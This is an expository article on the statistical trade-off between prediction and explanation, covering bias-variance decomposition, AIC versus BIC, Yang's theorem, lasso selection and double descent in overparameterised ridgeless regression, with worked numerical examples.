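# The trade-off between prediction and explanation, and why good prediction may need overparameterised models

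## What it means to predict and what it means to explain

Scientists fit statistical models to data mainly to predict or to explain. Prediction means estimating an outcome that nobody has observed yet, such as next month's sales or a new patient's response to a drug, and explanation means describing correctly how such outcomes come about. When data are scarce and noisy, the equation that predicts best may differ from the one that describes the world best, although many fields assume that a model good at either task will be good at both. According to newer work in machine learning, the best predictive model may also be very large, with more adjustable numbers than observations.

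### A case from drug trials

A treatment rarely helps every patient equally. Investigators can estimate how much a particular patient will gain by relating the treatment's effect to the patient's baseline risk, the risk of a bad outcome without treatment. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials*, a simulation study, compared several equations for this relation. The investigators generated the trial data by computer, so they knew the true relation.

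One candidate model was a straight line, in which the treatment effect changes at a constant rate as baseline risk rises. Another was a restricted cubic spline, which is a smooth curve. In some of the simulated trials the true relation was strongly curved, so the straight line was the wrong equation and the spline could come closer to the right one. Even so, in trials with 4,250 patients, about 785 of whom had bad outcomes, the straight line predicted individual benefit more accurately if the estimates of baseline risk were only moderately good.

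The result has limits, since the spline did better where the true effect changed direction as risk rose, especially if the treatment harmed some patients. It also did better in larger trials. With unlimited data the flexible curve would do better, but with a few thousand patients some of its bends reflect chance differences in who enrolled.

### Data, parameters and fit

The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces the observations, including its causes, its functional form (straight, curved, stepped) and its noise. Noise is the part of an outcome that the measured inputs do not determine, for example because nobody recorded some of the causes. Outside simulations, no one sees this process directly. The analyst has a sample of observations and a model, which is an equation containing unknown numbers called parameters. Fitting the model means using the sample to choose their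 values. A straight line, y = β₀ + β₁x, has two parameters, where β₀ is its height at x = 0 and β₁ is its slope.

The observations used to fit a model are its training data. The model looks more accurate on these data than it really is, because the fitting procedure has chosen the parameters to suit exactly these cases, including their chance features. Statisticians call this overfitting. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) give an example with 50 people and 20 weak predictors. On average, the fitted regression accounts for 45% of the variation in the outcome among those 50 people, but only 2% among new people. The true figure for the population is 7%. With 200 people and five stronger predictors, the gap shrinks to 32% against 30%.

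A fair measure of predictive accuracy therefore needs test data, which the analyst does not use to fit the model. The statistician Galit Shmueli writes in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the usual method is to split the sample at random into one part for fitting and one for testing. She recommends cross-validation when the sample is too small for this, which means fitting the model several times and holding back a different part of the sample each time.

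A model is misspecified if no choice of parameter values would make it match the data-generating process. *Using Akaike's information theoretic criterion in mixed-effects modeling of pharmacokinetic data* gives an example with simulated drug concentrations. The concentrations follow a power function of time, whereas the models that pharmacologists commonly fit are sums of exponential curves, so none of them can fit perfectly. Models of real drug data are probably misspecified too, because the processes that govern a drug's path through the body are so complicated. The paper therefore proposes looking for the model with the smallest prediction error instead of the correct model.

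A model is overparameterised when it has more parameters than there are training observations. *Deep learning for small and big data in psychiatry* gives the example of a straight line, which has two parameters, fitted to a single observation. Suppose the observation is x = 2, y = 4. Infinitely many lines pass through this point, including the one with intercept β₀ = 4 and slope β₁ = 0 and the one with β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 2, but at most one is the true relation. All of these lines interpolate, meaning they fit the training data exactly, including any noise in the observation.

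The data do not determine which line to choose, so another criterion is needed. Regularisation is anything, explicit or built into the fitting procedure, that favours some solutions over others that fit as well or better. In the example, preferring the smallest sum of squared parameters would select β₀ = 0.8 and β₁ = 1.6. Whether that line predicts well depends on whether the preference suits the process that generated the data.

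### Where prediction error comes from

The statistical argument about prediction and explanation rests on an identity. Take a new case with inputs x and outcome Y. Let f(x) be the average outcome that the data-generating process produces at x, and let f̂(x) be the fitted model's prediction. That prediction depends on which sample the analyst happened to draw. Write E for the average over all the samples and outcomes that could have occurred, and Var for the variance. Shmueli gives the expected squared error, from a standard textbook, as

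E[(Y − f̂(x))²] = Var(Y) + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x))

Expected squared error is the sum of irreducible noise, squared bias and variance. The error itself is the sum of three differences: between the outcome and f(x), between f(x) and the average prediction, and between the average prediction and the actual one. Squaring this sum gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average to zero because the noise in a new case is independent of the training sample and a prediction's deviations from its own average cancel out.

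Irreducible noise is the error that would remain if the analyst had the right equation and knew every parameter exactly. Bias is how far the predictions miss on average, across all the samples the analyst might have drawn. Misspecification and regularisation both cause it. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Squared bias and variance together make up the excess error, which a better model could reduce.

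Yarkoni and Westfall compare the two parts of excess error, bias and variance, to two ways of missing at darts. One player's darts land close together but to the left of the bull's eye, which is bias. Another player's darts scatter all over the board, which is variance even if the scatter centres on the bull's eye. Yarkoni and Westfall also describe a deliberately silly model that gives everyone an extraversion score of 15. Its predictions never change from sample to sample, so it has no variance and all its excess error is bias.

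A wrong equation can predict better than the correct one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the noise is 9. A straight line has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, for a total error of 11. The correct curve has no bias, but its variance is 3 because it has more parameters to estimate, so its total error is 12. In simple regressions, collecting four times as much data cuts variance to about a quarter. The line's error would then fall to 10.25 and the curve's to 9.75, so the correct equation would predict better.

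Someone who wants to explain will try to keep bias low, because bias is distance from the truth. A forecaster cares only about total error and will accept bias when it reduces variance by a larger amount. Much of regularisation does this deliberately. In a study of pupils grouped by school, for instance, a multilevel model pulls each school's estimate towards the average of all schools, which biases the individual estimates but usually improves the predictions.

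### Three meanings of "explanation"

Writers on this subject use "explanation" for at least three different things, and a result about one need not carry over to the others.

Shmueli uses "explanation" to mean causal explanation, which is using a statistical model to test a hypothesis about what causes what. Her comparison of online auction studies shows that explanation and prediction differ even in their choice of inputs. One group of economists used 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what determines the final price. They left out the number of bidders, although it very likely affects the price, because it depends on the bidders' own choices and would have distorted the estimated effects of the other factors. A forecaster predicting the final price of an auction already under way doesn't need to worry about that distortion and would include the number of bids so far, which is available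 and useful.

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024), a paper about scientists who read predictive models as accounts of nature, uses a broader sense of explanation. It also counts the careful description of patterns, such as the size of sex differences in a trait or the network of correlations among symptoms. Such work may leave causes open, but it aims to get the structure of the phenomenon right. Success at this is called recovery, which means that the fitted model's structure or coefficients match those of the data-generating process. Good predictions are weak evidence of recovery, because an input can improve a forecast for reasons unrelated to its importance, such as having less measurement error than the other inputs.

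Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a model computes, whether or not the model describes the world accurately. Del Giudice says a good scientific explanation should be both accurate and interpretable, and notes that the two can conflict.

A dispute in drug safety shows that the model that explains more does not always predict better. Some drugs disturb the electrical rhythm of the heart by blocking ion channels, the pores through which charged particles enter and leave heart cells. Biophysical models simulate the resulting currents in a single cell, with tens of differential equations and hundreds of parameters. Mistry (2018), in *Complex versus simple models*, compared two of them with a one-line formula that adds up the percentage block of the channels that help the cell reset after a beat and subtracts the percentage block of those that help it fire. On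 the data set with the most channels, the formula scored 0.77 at distinguishing drugs with a known risk of one dangerous arrhythmia from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The biophysical models scored 0.63 and 0.59, though one of them could use only six of the seven channels.

The simple sum is easy to follow but does not describe a heart cell. The biophysical models come much closer to describing one but are much harder to follow. The comparison between them is weaker evidence about the bias–variance argument than it looks, because the data sets were small and the true process is unknown. Mistry also attributes the large models' poor predictions to errors in their structure, which cause bias rather than variance and can occur even when a mechanism is described in detail. *Assessing drug safety by identifying the axis of arrhythmia in cardiomyocyte electrophysiology* describes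 a continuing disagreement, in which one camp defends the biophysical models for what they explain and the other defends the simple sum for what it predicts with little computation.

The bias–variance identity is relevant to recovery and causal explanation because it measures a gap between a fitted equation and the process that generated the data. Its relevance to causal explanation is only partial, since even a model with no bias gives only the average outcome for given inputs, whatever causes that outcome. The identity also has no term for how easily a person can understand the model, so interpretability needs its own evidence.

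### Origins of the distinction

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) is a classic statement of the view that explanation and prediction are one activity, which philosophers call the symmetry thesis. It argues that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. In the paper's example, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water first drops and then rises. The drop follows from the laws of thermal expansion and the fact that the glass warms before the mercury does. A prediction has the same form, and differs only in that the deduction is made before the event rather than after it. Hempel and Oppenheim called this difference merely "pragmatic", and held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have been used to predict the event.

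Shmueli traces the habit of running the two goals together back to this essay. The thesis does not contradict the statistical argument, though, because it covers a different situation. Hempel and Oppenheim required the laws in an explanation to be true, and they set aside statistical laws to consider only laws without exceptions. Someone who already has such laws has nothing to estimate from a sample. With no noise, bias or variance, the best explanation is also the best forecast. The statisticians Konishi and Kitagawa, whom Shmueli quotes, similarly say that finding the true structure and predicting well may amount to the same thing if the data are infinite or free of noise, but that the two differ significantly when the data are finite and noisy.

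*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) is the best-known statement of the divide within statistics. Leo Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into outcomes, and described two cultures of statisticians. Members of the data modelling culture assume a particular mechanism inside the box, such as a linear regression with random noise, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. They check the model by how well it fits the data at hand. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any procedure that predicts outcomes well from the inputs, and check it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman guessed, as part of a polemic, that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

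Breiman had come to the minority view as a consultant. In one project, the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a chemical compound contained chlorine, using only its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman's group had 30,000 compounds of known structure. They set 5,000 aside for testing and built a decision tree, a branching series of yes–no questions chosen from a list of 1,500. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without, and it did not model how the spectra arise.

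Breiman thought accurate prediction could help explain nature. He held that the closer a model's outputs are to nature's, the better the model reproduces the natural phenomenon, and that accurate black boxes can yield more reliable information about nature than conventional models do. Shmueli denies that a model's accuracy shows it is true, citing Hagerty and Srinivasan, who had earlier called this inference invalid. Breiman's own paper gives a reason for caution, since many models can predict about equally well while implying different explanations of the data, which he called the Rashomon effect. A later comment on his paper, *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, adds a "causal modeling" culture to his two and guesses that in 2016 it was as small as the algorithmic culture had been in 2001.

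### The two claims

Researchers debate two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a false model can predict better than the true one, where "the true one" means the right equation with parameters estimated from the data at hand. If the analyst also knew the right parameter values, the only remaining error would be noise, and no other model could predict better on average. Whether a false model predicts better therefore depends largely on how well the true one is fitted. *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data* (Perretti, Munch and Sugihara, 2013) reports that methods with no mechanism forecast species abundance better than the correct mechanistic model did. This conclusion is open to dispute, because fitting the mechanistic model differently may remove its disadvantage.

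The other claim is that with limited data the best predictor may be overparameterised. Breiman advised statisticians to add inputs where the textbooks told them to remove some. One of his examples is a support vector machine that read handwritten postcode digits from 256-pixel images. It used products of up to four pixel values as additional inputs, which allows roughly 186 million terms, far more than the 7,291 training images. It misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.1% for a neural network that its designers had tailored to the same data. After two more decades of such results, Del Giudice wrote that the most accurate model may be overparameterised, depending on the method and the data.

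These claims seem to conflict. In textbook examples, the false models that predict better than the true one are too small, such as a straight line fitted to a curve or a model that uses one input when the outcome depends on two. An overparameterised model is too large, with far more parameters than the data can determine. Shmueli noticed the conflict in 2010, observing that many successful predictive models are very complex despite the advice that they should be simpler than explanatory ones. She suggested only that what counts as too complicated depends on the task. In terms of the identity, a small model predicts well because it has few parameters to estimate, which keeps its variance low. An overparameterised model has many, so if it predicts well on limited data, something else must be keeping its variance low.

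## When a false but smaller model predicts better than the true one

For linear regression, there is an exact formula for when a smaller, false model predicts better than the true one. In the appendix to her paper, Shmueli considers a process with two inputs:

Y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

Here ε is noise with variance σ². She compares two regressions fitted by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors on the training data. One regression uses both predictors, so it has the same form as the process. The other omits x₂, so it is false unless β₂ is zero.

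### Leaving out a real predictor

Suppose both predictors have mean 0 and variance 1, and we average the error over the n pairs of input values in the sample. When fitted by least squares, the true model has no bias, and each of its two coefficients adds σ²/n to the average variance of its predictions, so its excess error is 2σ²/n.

The false model estimates one coefficient, so its variance is only σ²/n. To find its bias, write b for the omitted coefficient β₂ and r for the correlation between the predictors. If they are correlated, x₁ can stand in for part of x₂. The best linear guess at x₂ is r times x₁, and the part of x₂ that this guess misses has a variance of 1 − r². The false model's predictions are off by b times that missing part, so its average squared bias is b²(1 − r²). It predicts better than the true model when

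b²(1 − r²) + σ²/n < 2σ²/n

which simplifies to

n × b² × (1 − r²) < σ²

Shmueli gives a more general condition, from Wu, Harris and McAuley (2007), that covers any number of omitted predictors.

Suppose b = 0.2 and σ² = 1. If the predictors are uncorrelated, the false model predicts better in samples smaller than 25. If their correlation is 0.9, it predicts better in samples smaller than about 132. The table shows the excess error of each model.

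| Sample size | True model | False model, r = 0 | False model, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.108 |
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.043 | 0.010 |

As the sample grows, the true model's error falls towards zero, while the false model's error levels off at its squared bias. With enough data, the true model therefore predicts better, provided the process generating the data stays the same. If the omitted effect is large, the true model may predict better at every sample size. For example, with b = 1 and uncorrelated predictors, the false model would predict better only if the sample had fewer than one observation.

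Shmueli lists the circumstances that favour the false model: noisy data, small omitted coefficients, highly correlated predictors, and a small sample or a narrow range of values for the omitted variable. Each corresponds to a term in the inequality, and together they reduce to one condition. The variance of the least-squares estimate of b is σ²/(n(1 − r²)), so omitting x₂ improves prediction exactly when b is smaller than its standard error, meaning that the effect is real but too small to measure with the available data.

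Omitting x₂ also biases the false model's coefficient for x₁, which includes some of the effect of x₂ and is β₁ + rb on average. With r = 0.9 and b = 0.2, that is 0.18 too high. In one small study this bias may be smaller than the scatter in the true model's estimate, but it does not shrink with more data. Pooling a hundred such studies would reduce the scatter in the false model's estimate but leave the bias at 0.18.

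Both models in this comparison are fitted by least squares, but there are better ways to fit the true one. With n = 25 and uncorrelated predictors, the two models tie because the second predictor adds 0.04 to the error of each, as variance in the true model and as squared bias in the false one. If an analyst kept x₂ but halved its estimated coefficient, that predictor would add only 0.02, with 0.01 from variance and 0.01 from squared bias. So the true model with some regularisation can beat both least-squares fits. But the best amount of shrinkage depends on b, which the analyst does not know.

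### Crude weights in psychology

Psychologists knew long before Shmueli's paper that crude models can forecast well. In 1979, Robyn Dawes wrote about "improper" linear models, whose weights are not chosen to fit the outcome as closely as possible. The simplest kind uses unit weights, which means the forecaster puts all the predictors on the same scale and adds them up. Del Giudice cites Dawes, along with Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), for the finding that such biased, oversimplified models can predict better than ordinary regression.

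A unit-weighted model keeps every predictor, but it can predict better than the true model for the same reason as a model that omits some. Suppose five uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, have true coefficients of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the noise variance is 1. Ordinary regression estimates five coefficients, so its excess error is 5/n. A model that adds up the predictors and estimates one common weight has a variance of only 1/n. Its weight is 0.3 on average, which gives a squared bias of 0.10. It therefore predicts better than regression in samples smaller than 40, even though four of its five weights are wrong. However, the forecaster must know beforehand whether each predictor's effect is positive or negative.

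Yarkoni and Westfall advise psychologists to put prediction first, arguing that simple, biased models can outpredict more realistic ones. Psychology often meets the conditions in Shmueli's list, since many of its effects are small and its measurements are noisy. Yarkoni and Westfall also doubt that behaviour will always be simple enough to capture in a model people can understand. They expect a short-term focus on prediction to improve explanation in the long run.

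As part of their case, Yarkoni and Westfall cite Simmons and colleagues, who showed that moderate freedom in the analysis, such as choosing between two outcome measures after seeing the results, can raise the false positive rate above 60%. Yarkoni and Westfall treat this as overfitting by the researcher rather than by the model. It is a good reason to test findings on new data, but it is not a case where a truer model predicts worse, because a false positive neither describes the world nor helps to predict it.

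Del Giudice accepts that more attention to prediction could help psychology, but warns that when a procedure improves prediction by adding bias, researchers should not read its coefficients as a description of the phenomenon.

### What AIC and BIC are for

An analyst with real data cannot check Shmueli's inequality because b and σ² are unknown, so the data have to guide the choice of model as well as the estimates. That choice is usually based on z, the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. Omitting the predictor improves prediction when the true coefficient, divided by the same standard error and squared, is below 1. Chance error in the estimate makes z² too large by 1 on average, so a sensible rule is to omit the predictor when z² is below 2.

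With a known noise variance, this is also the rule that follows from the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. Let k be the number of parameters in a model and ℓ its log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the fitted model assigns to the training data. The analyst chooses the model with the smallest value of

AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

The main alternative is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which has a heavier penalty:

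BIC = −2ℓ + k log n

Akaike devised AIC for prediction. As *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) explains, he wanted to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a fitted model's probabilities are from the true ones. Schwarz, who proposed BIC in 1978, instead wanted to find the model with the highest probability of being true, given the data.

AIC keeps a predictor that has no effect about 16% of the time, however large the sample, because z² exceeds 2 that often by chance. BIC keeps it only if z² exceeds log n, which happens about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% with 10,000. But BIC is more likely than AIC to drop a predictor with a small real effect. With 10,000 observations, BIC keeps a predictor only if its estimate is more than about three standard errors from zero.

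Statisticians call a selection rule consistent if its probability of choosing the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) defines the true model for this purpose as the smallest candidate that contains the real process. BIC is usually consistent and AIC usually is not, but *Strong consistency of the AIC, BIC, Cp and KOO methods* (2018) proves that AIC can be consistent in some high-dimensional regressions with several outcome variables.

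The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's work into the philosophy of science in 1994, in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions*. They read it as an answer to the old question of why scientists should prefer simple theories. A family of curves with many adjustable parameters tends to overfit, and Akaike's penalty corrects for this. Scientists can then value simplicity because it helps a theory predict, without assuming that nature is simple. On this reading, it is not a serious fault that AIC sometimes keeps a superfluous parameter, since its purpose is accurate prediction.

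The case for AIC is stronger when none of the candidate models is true. For example, an autoregression predicts each value in a series from a fixed number of earlier values, but the real process may depend on the whole past. BIC then cannot select a true model, and according to *Bridging AIC and BIC*, AIC typically produces smaller errors.

### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that, in one important sense, no rule can combine the strengths of both criteria. His theorem concerns the worst case, a rule's largest average excess error over all possible values of the true coefficients. In ordinary regression with a fixed number of predictors, the best possible worst case shrinks in proportion to 1/n. AIC achieves this rate, but no consistent rule can.

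Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, work through the proof for a single predictor x. The outcome is either pure noise or βx plus noise. For simplicity, let x and the noise each have variance 1. The rule keeps x if z is above a threshold and otherwise predicts zero.

The rule is consistent only if its threshold rises without limit as the sample grows. Otherwise, a predictor with no effect would keep passing it with some fixed probability, as happens with AIC.

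Suppose the true β is such that z averages half the threshold. As the threshold rises, a typical z falls further below it, until the rule almost always drops x. Dropping x introduces a squared bias of β². Multiplying β² by n gives the square of half the threshold, which also rises without limit. The rule's worst-case error therefore shrinks more slowly than 1/n.

With BIC and a million observations, the threshold is about 3.7 and the troublesome β is about 0.0019. BIC would drop this predictor about 97% of the time, and its excess error would be more than three times that of a regression that always kept it, but that excess is only a few millionths of the noise variance.

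Casella and Consonni object that the proof depends on extreme, even "pathological", coefficient values. Its β changes with the sample size so that it always stays at half the rule's threshold, where the rule misses it. If β were slightly above the threshold, the same rule would almost always keep the predictor. They show that a rule can be both consistent and optimal in the worst case if such sequences of β are excluded.

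This objection limits the practical importance of the theorem but does not refute it. For any fixed effect, BIC's problem eventually disappears, because the effect passes the threshold as the sample grows. But an analyst with one sample cannot know that the effect of interest lies outside the range where BIC does badly. That range also widens very slowly. BIC drops a parameter whose estimate is five standard errors from zero only when log n exceeds 25, which takes about 72 billion observations.

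*Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves a similar result outside regression, for mixture models. These models treat a population as a blend of several groups, and the analyst has to decide how many. In a simplified choice between one group and two, an AIC-like rule achieves the best worst-case error, while the worst-case error of any consistent rule is larger by a factor that grows without limit.

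### Attempts to combine the two aims

A method is more likely to achieve both efficiency and consistency if the true process stays fixed as the sample grows. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) distinguishes worst-case performance from asymptotic efficiency, which concerns error under one fixed process. One way to aim for efficiency and consistency together is to let the data choose between AIC and BIC. Yang proposed a form of cross-validation that, given enough data, selects whichever predicts better.

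Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, started from the observation that the model that predicts best often changes as data accumulate. They illustrated this with two models of the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicted each character from the character before it, and the other, larger model used the previous two.

The smaller model predicted better for roughly the first 100,000 characters. By then, its total prediction error was about 40,000 bits lower than the larger model's. The larger model predicted better after that, but its total error remained higher until about character 310,000.

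Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by how probable the data make them, gave most weight to the smaller model throughout this period because that model had still predicted better overall. As a result, its predictions were worse than they could have been for some 210,000 characters. The example shows on real data that a larger model may need a very long sample before it is worth using. It does not compare a false model with a true one, because neither model is a realistic account of English prose.

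Van Erven and his co-authors proposed the switch distribution, which assigns probabilities to sequences of models instead of to single models. One sequence might use the smaller model for the first 100,000 characters and the larger one afterwards. In the Wilde example, the method began to follow the larger model almost as soon as that model became the better predictor.

Van Erven and colleagues proved that the switch distribution is consistent under broad conditions and that, in several settings, its predictions improve at the best possible rate. This seems to contradict Yang's result. They suspect, but have not proved, that the results differ because they and Yang measure error differently. They sum the errors at every sample size up to n for a fixed process, whereas Yang considers only the error at n and lets the worst-case process change with n.

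Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, later tested the method by a measure closer to Yang's. They found that, for a choice between two models, one a special case of the other, switching's worst-case rate is slower than the best possible by a factor of about log log n. BIC's is slower by a factor of about log n. At a million observations these factors are roughly 2.6 and 13.8, though they describe rates of growth and leave out constants.

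Sober suggested in 2004 that there might be no way to combine the two approaches, because statisticians designed one for prediction and the other for finding the truth. Yang's theorem supports him in the strict worst case. The work on switching suggests that, when both models have few parameters, a method can pursue both aims and lose very little.

### The lasso and the true variables

Many analysts now choose predictors with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty shrinks the coefficients and sets some to exactly zero, which removes those predictors from the model. Analysts usually choose the strength of the penalty that gives the best predictions, but this does not guarantee that the remaining predictors are the ones that matter.

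Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, proved that this assumption can fail at any sample size. In their simplest case, x₁ has a positive effect on the outcome and x₂ has none. They chose the penalty that gives the smallest actual prediction error, which requires knowing the true coefficients. Even with this penalty, the lasso selected x₁ alone only a quarter of the time, whatever the correlation between the predictors.

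In this case the lasso moves both least-squares coefficients towards zero by the same amount and removes any coefficient smaller than that amount. The estimated coefficient of x₂ is entirely chance error, so removing x₂ takes a shift at least as large as that error. That shift also reduces the coefficient of x₁, which is harmless only if least squares overestimated the effect of x₁ by at least as much. Otherwise, a smaller shift that leaves x₂ in the model predicts better.

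Least squares overestimates the effect of x₁ half the time, and in half of those cases the overestimate is larger than the error in x₂, so the probability is one quarter. More data shrink both errors but do not change how often one exceeds the other.

The probability of selecting the right model falls as the number of superfluous predictors rises. It is 1 in 20 when only one of ten uncorrelated predictors has an effect. Leng and colleagues also ran simulations with 40, 400 and 4,000 observations. With two predictors, the lasso found the right model in 16% to 27% of the data sets. With four, two of which had an effect, it did so in 9% to 20%. These rates showed no sign of improving as the samples grew. Yet the lasso's squared prediction error was between a third and a half lower than that of least squares in most settings.

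These models are usually wrong because they contain too many predictors. *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) reports that Meinshausen and Bühlmann reached a similar conclusion for larger problems, where the best penalty for prediction leaves many noise variables in the model. A false model that predicts well may therefore include more predictors than the true one, as long as the extra predictors have small coefficients.

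Leng and colleagues do not regard this as a criticism of the lasso, because accuracy is the main concern in most applications. An analyst who wants the true variables can use a heavier penalty, or set small coefficients to zero afterwards. Either change can make the selection consistent, but Yang's theorem then applies to the resulting method's worst-case prediction error.

The superfluous predictors in these examples do not explain why a very large model would predict well. They stay in because removing them would require shrinking the other coefficients too much, and a model that left them out without this extra shrinkage would predict better still. In ordinary least squares, extra parameters increase the variance of the predictions. With k predictors, the average variance at the observed inputs is kσ²/n, which reaches σ² when k equals n and the model fits every observation exactly. When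 k exceeds n, least squares no longer has a unique solution, and the formula behind Shmueli's result does not apply.

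## Why more parameters than observations can be needed

An overparameterised linear regression has many solutions that fit the training data exactly. Analysts commonly choose the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, a method called minimum-norm least squares because the norm is the square root of that sum. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) derives how well this solution predicts.

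### The smallest exact solution

Suppose there are n observations and p predictors, with p larger than n. Each observation gives one equation that the coefficients must satisfy. This leaves p − n directions in which the coefficients can change without altering the fit to any observation. The minimum-norm solution has no component in any of these directions. In the earlier example, the minimum-norm rule picked out one line through a single observation.

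Let X be the table of predictor values, with one row per observation, and let y be the list of outcomes. The solution is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

It is closely related to ridge regression, which minimises the squared training error plus a penalty of λ times the sum of squared coefficients. The ridge solution is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

where I is the identity matrix. As λ shrinks to zero, this becomes the minimum-norm solution.

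Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the coefficients in whatever direction reduces the training error fastest. Hastie and colleagues show that it also ends at the minimum-norm solution if it starts with all coefficients at zero and takes small enough steps. The fitting procedure therefore regularises the model even when the analyst doesn't ask for small coefficients.

Adding predictors can make predictions less variable. For example, if one observation has an outcome of 4 and p predictors that all equal 1, the minimum-norm solution gives each predictor a coefficient of 4/p, so the squared coefficients sum to 16/p. For new cases whose predictors are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the model's predictions also have a variance of 16/p, which is 4 with four predictors and 0.04 with 400. The extra predictors reduce the influence of noise in the original outcome on new predictions, but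 they also reduce the influence of the real signal.

### Error on either side of the interpolation point

Hastie and colleagues made this exact for a simple process. The predictors are independent with variance 1, and the outcome is a linear function of them plus noise. "Signal" here means the variance of the part of the outcome that the predictors determine, which equals the sum of the squared true coefficients. Write g for p/n. As n and p grow with g fixed, the excess error approaches

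noise × g/(1 − g) when g is below 1

signal × (1 − 1/g) + noise/(g − 1) when g is above 1

When g is below 1, the procedure is ordinary least squares, which has no bias here, so all the excess error is variance. This variance is somewhat larger than the kσ²/n given earlier because new cases have different inputs from those in the sample. As g approaches 1, the variance grows without limit because some combinations of predictors hardly vary in the sample, and least squares gives them huge coefficients to fit the noise.

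When g is above 1, the first term is squared bias. The observations provide information about the coefficients in only n of the p possible directions, so on average the fit captures a fraction n/p of the signal. The second term is variance, which falls as p grows because of the dilution just described. The total can therefore rise to a peak at g = 1 and fall again as g increases further, a pattern known as double descent.

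A model can still predict poorly after its error has fallen from the peak. If the signal is no larger than the noise, minimum-norm regression predicts worse at every g above 1 than a model that ignores the predictors. If the signal is five times the noise, minimum-norm regression predicts better than that model once g passes 1.25, and it does best near 1.8. Its excess error there is about 3.5 times the noise, compared with 5 times for the model that ignores the predictors.

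### A thousand small effects

Suppose a sample has 500 observations, but the outcome depends on 1,000 uncorrelated predictors, each with variance 1, so the true equation is larger than the sample. Every true coefficient has a magnitude of about 0.032. Half are positive and half negative, but the analyst doesn't know which. Signal and noise both have a variance of 1. The table gives the approximate excess errors, calculated from Hastie and colleagues' large-sample formulas.

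| Method | Predictors used | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the mean | 0 | 1.00 |
| Least squares | any 10 | 1.03 |
| Least squares | any 100 | 1.38 |
| Minimum norm | all 1,000 | 1.50 |
| Tuned ridge | any 100 | 0.98 |
| Tuned ridge | any 500 | 0.90 |
| Tuned ridge | all 1,000 | 0.78 |

Leaving predictors out of a model increases its prediction error in two ways. Least squares on 100 predictors misses 0.9 of the signal, and the missing part also acts as extra noise during fitting, which raises the noise from 1 to 1.9. With g = 0.2, this noise adds 1.9 × 0.25, or about 0.48, to the 0.9, for a total of 1.38.

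Adding predictors to the least-squares model makes its predictions worse here. Each new predictor adds 0.001 of signal but about 0.004 of variance, because its coefficient is only about half its standard error. By the omitted-variable result, the analyst would predict better by dropping all the predictors and using the mean.

Ridge regression does better than the mean with the same weak predictors. The best penalty λ for a model that uses all of them is p × noise/signal, which is 1,000 in this case. When signal and noise are both 1, the excess error E at the best penalty solves

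gE² + E − g = 0

With g = 2, E is (√17 − 1)/4, or about 0.78. The analyst does not know the signal or the noise, but can choose the penalty by cross-validation, holding back one observation at a time. Hastie and colleagues prove that in large samples a penalty chosen this way gives the same error as the ideal penalty.

Tuned ridge improves prediction modestly, capturing about 22% of the signal and reducing the total squared error from 2.00 to 1.78. But many of its coefficients would mislead anyone who read them as findings about individual effects. The estimated and true coefficients have a correlation of only about 0.47, roughly three in ten estimates have the wrong sign, and the estimates are on average about a fifth the size of the true values. The predictions still improve because they add up the contributions of 1,000 estimates, most of which have the right sign.

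Now suppose the analyst collects 100,000 observations, so the same equation is no longer overparameterised. Ordinary least squares on all 1,000 predictors then has an excess error of about 0.01. Each true coefficient is about ten times its standard error, and the correlation between estimated and true coefficients is about 0.995, so the fitted equation both predicts well and recovers the true coefficients accurately.

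### What the extra parameters contribute

In the example, adding predictors helped ridge regression because each one carried some signal. Adding 1,000 more predictors that have no effect on the outcome raises the excess error of tuned ridge from 0.78 to 0.88, but lowers the error of minimum-norm regression from 1.50 to 1.08. They help minimum-norm regression only because it has too little regularisation, and spreading the fitted noise over more coefficients adds some.

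Useless predictors can replace the penalty. Suppose the analyst adds a million of them, each with a variance of 0.001, to the original 1,000. Minimum-norm regression then fits all 500 outcomes exactly, including the noise, but its excess error is about 0.78, the same as with tuned ridge regression.

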